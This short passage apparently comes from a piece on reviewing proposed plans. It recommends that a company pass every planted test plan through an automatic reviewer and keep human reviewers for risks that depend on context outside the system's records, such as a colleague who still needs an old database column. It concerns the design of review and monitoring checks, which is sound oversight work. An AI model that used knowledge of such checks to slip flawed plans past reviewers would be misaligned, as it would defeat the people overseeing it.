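The company should also run every planted plan past an automatic reviewer. Having people write reasons about flaws that software already catches does little good. Their time is better spent on plans whose danger depends on something outside the system's records, such as a colleague in billing who still needs the old column.
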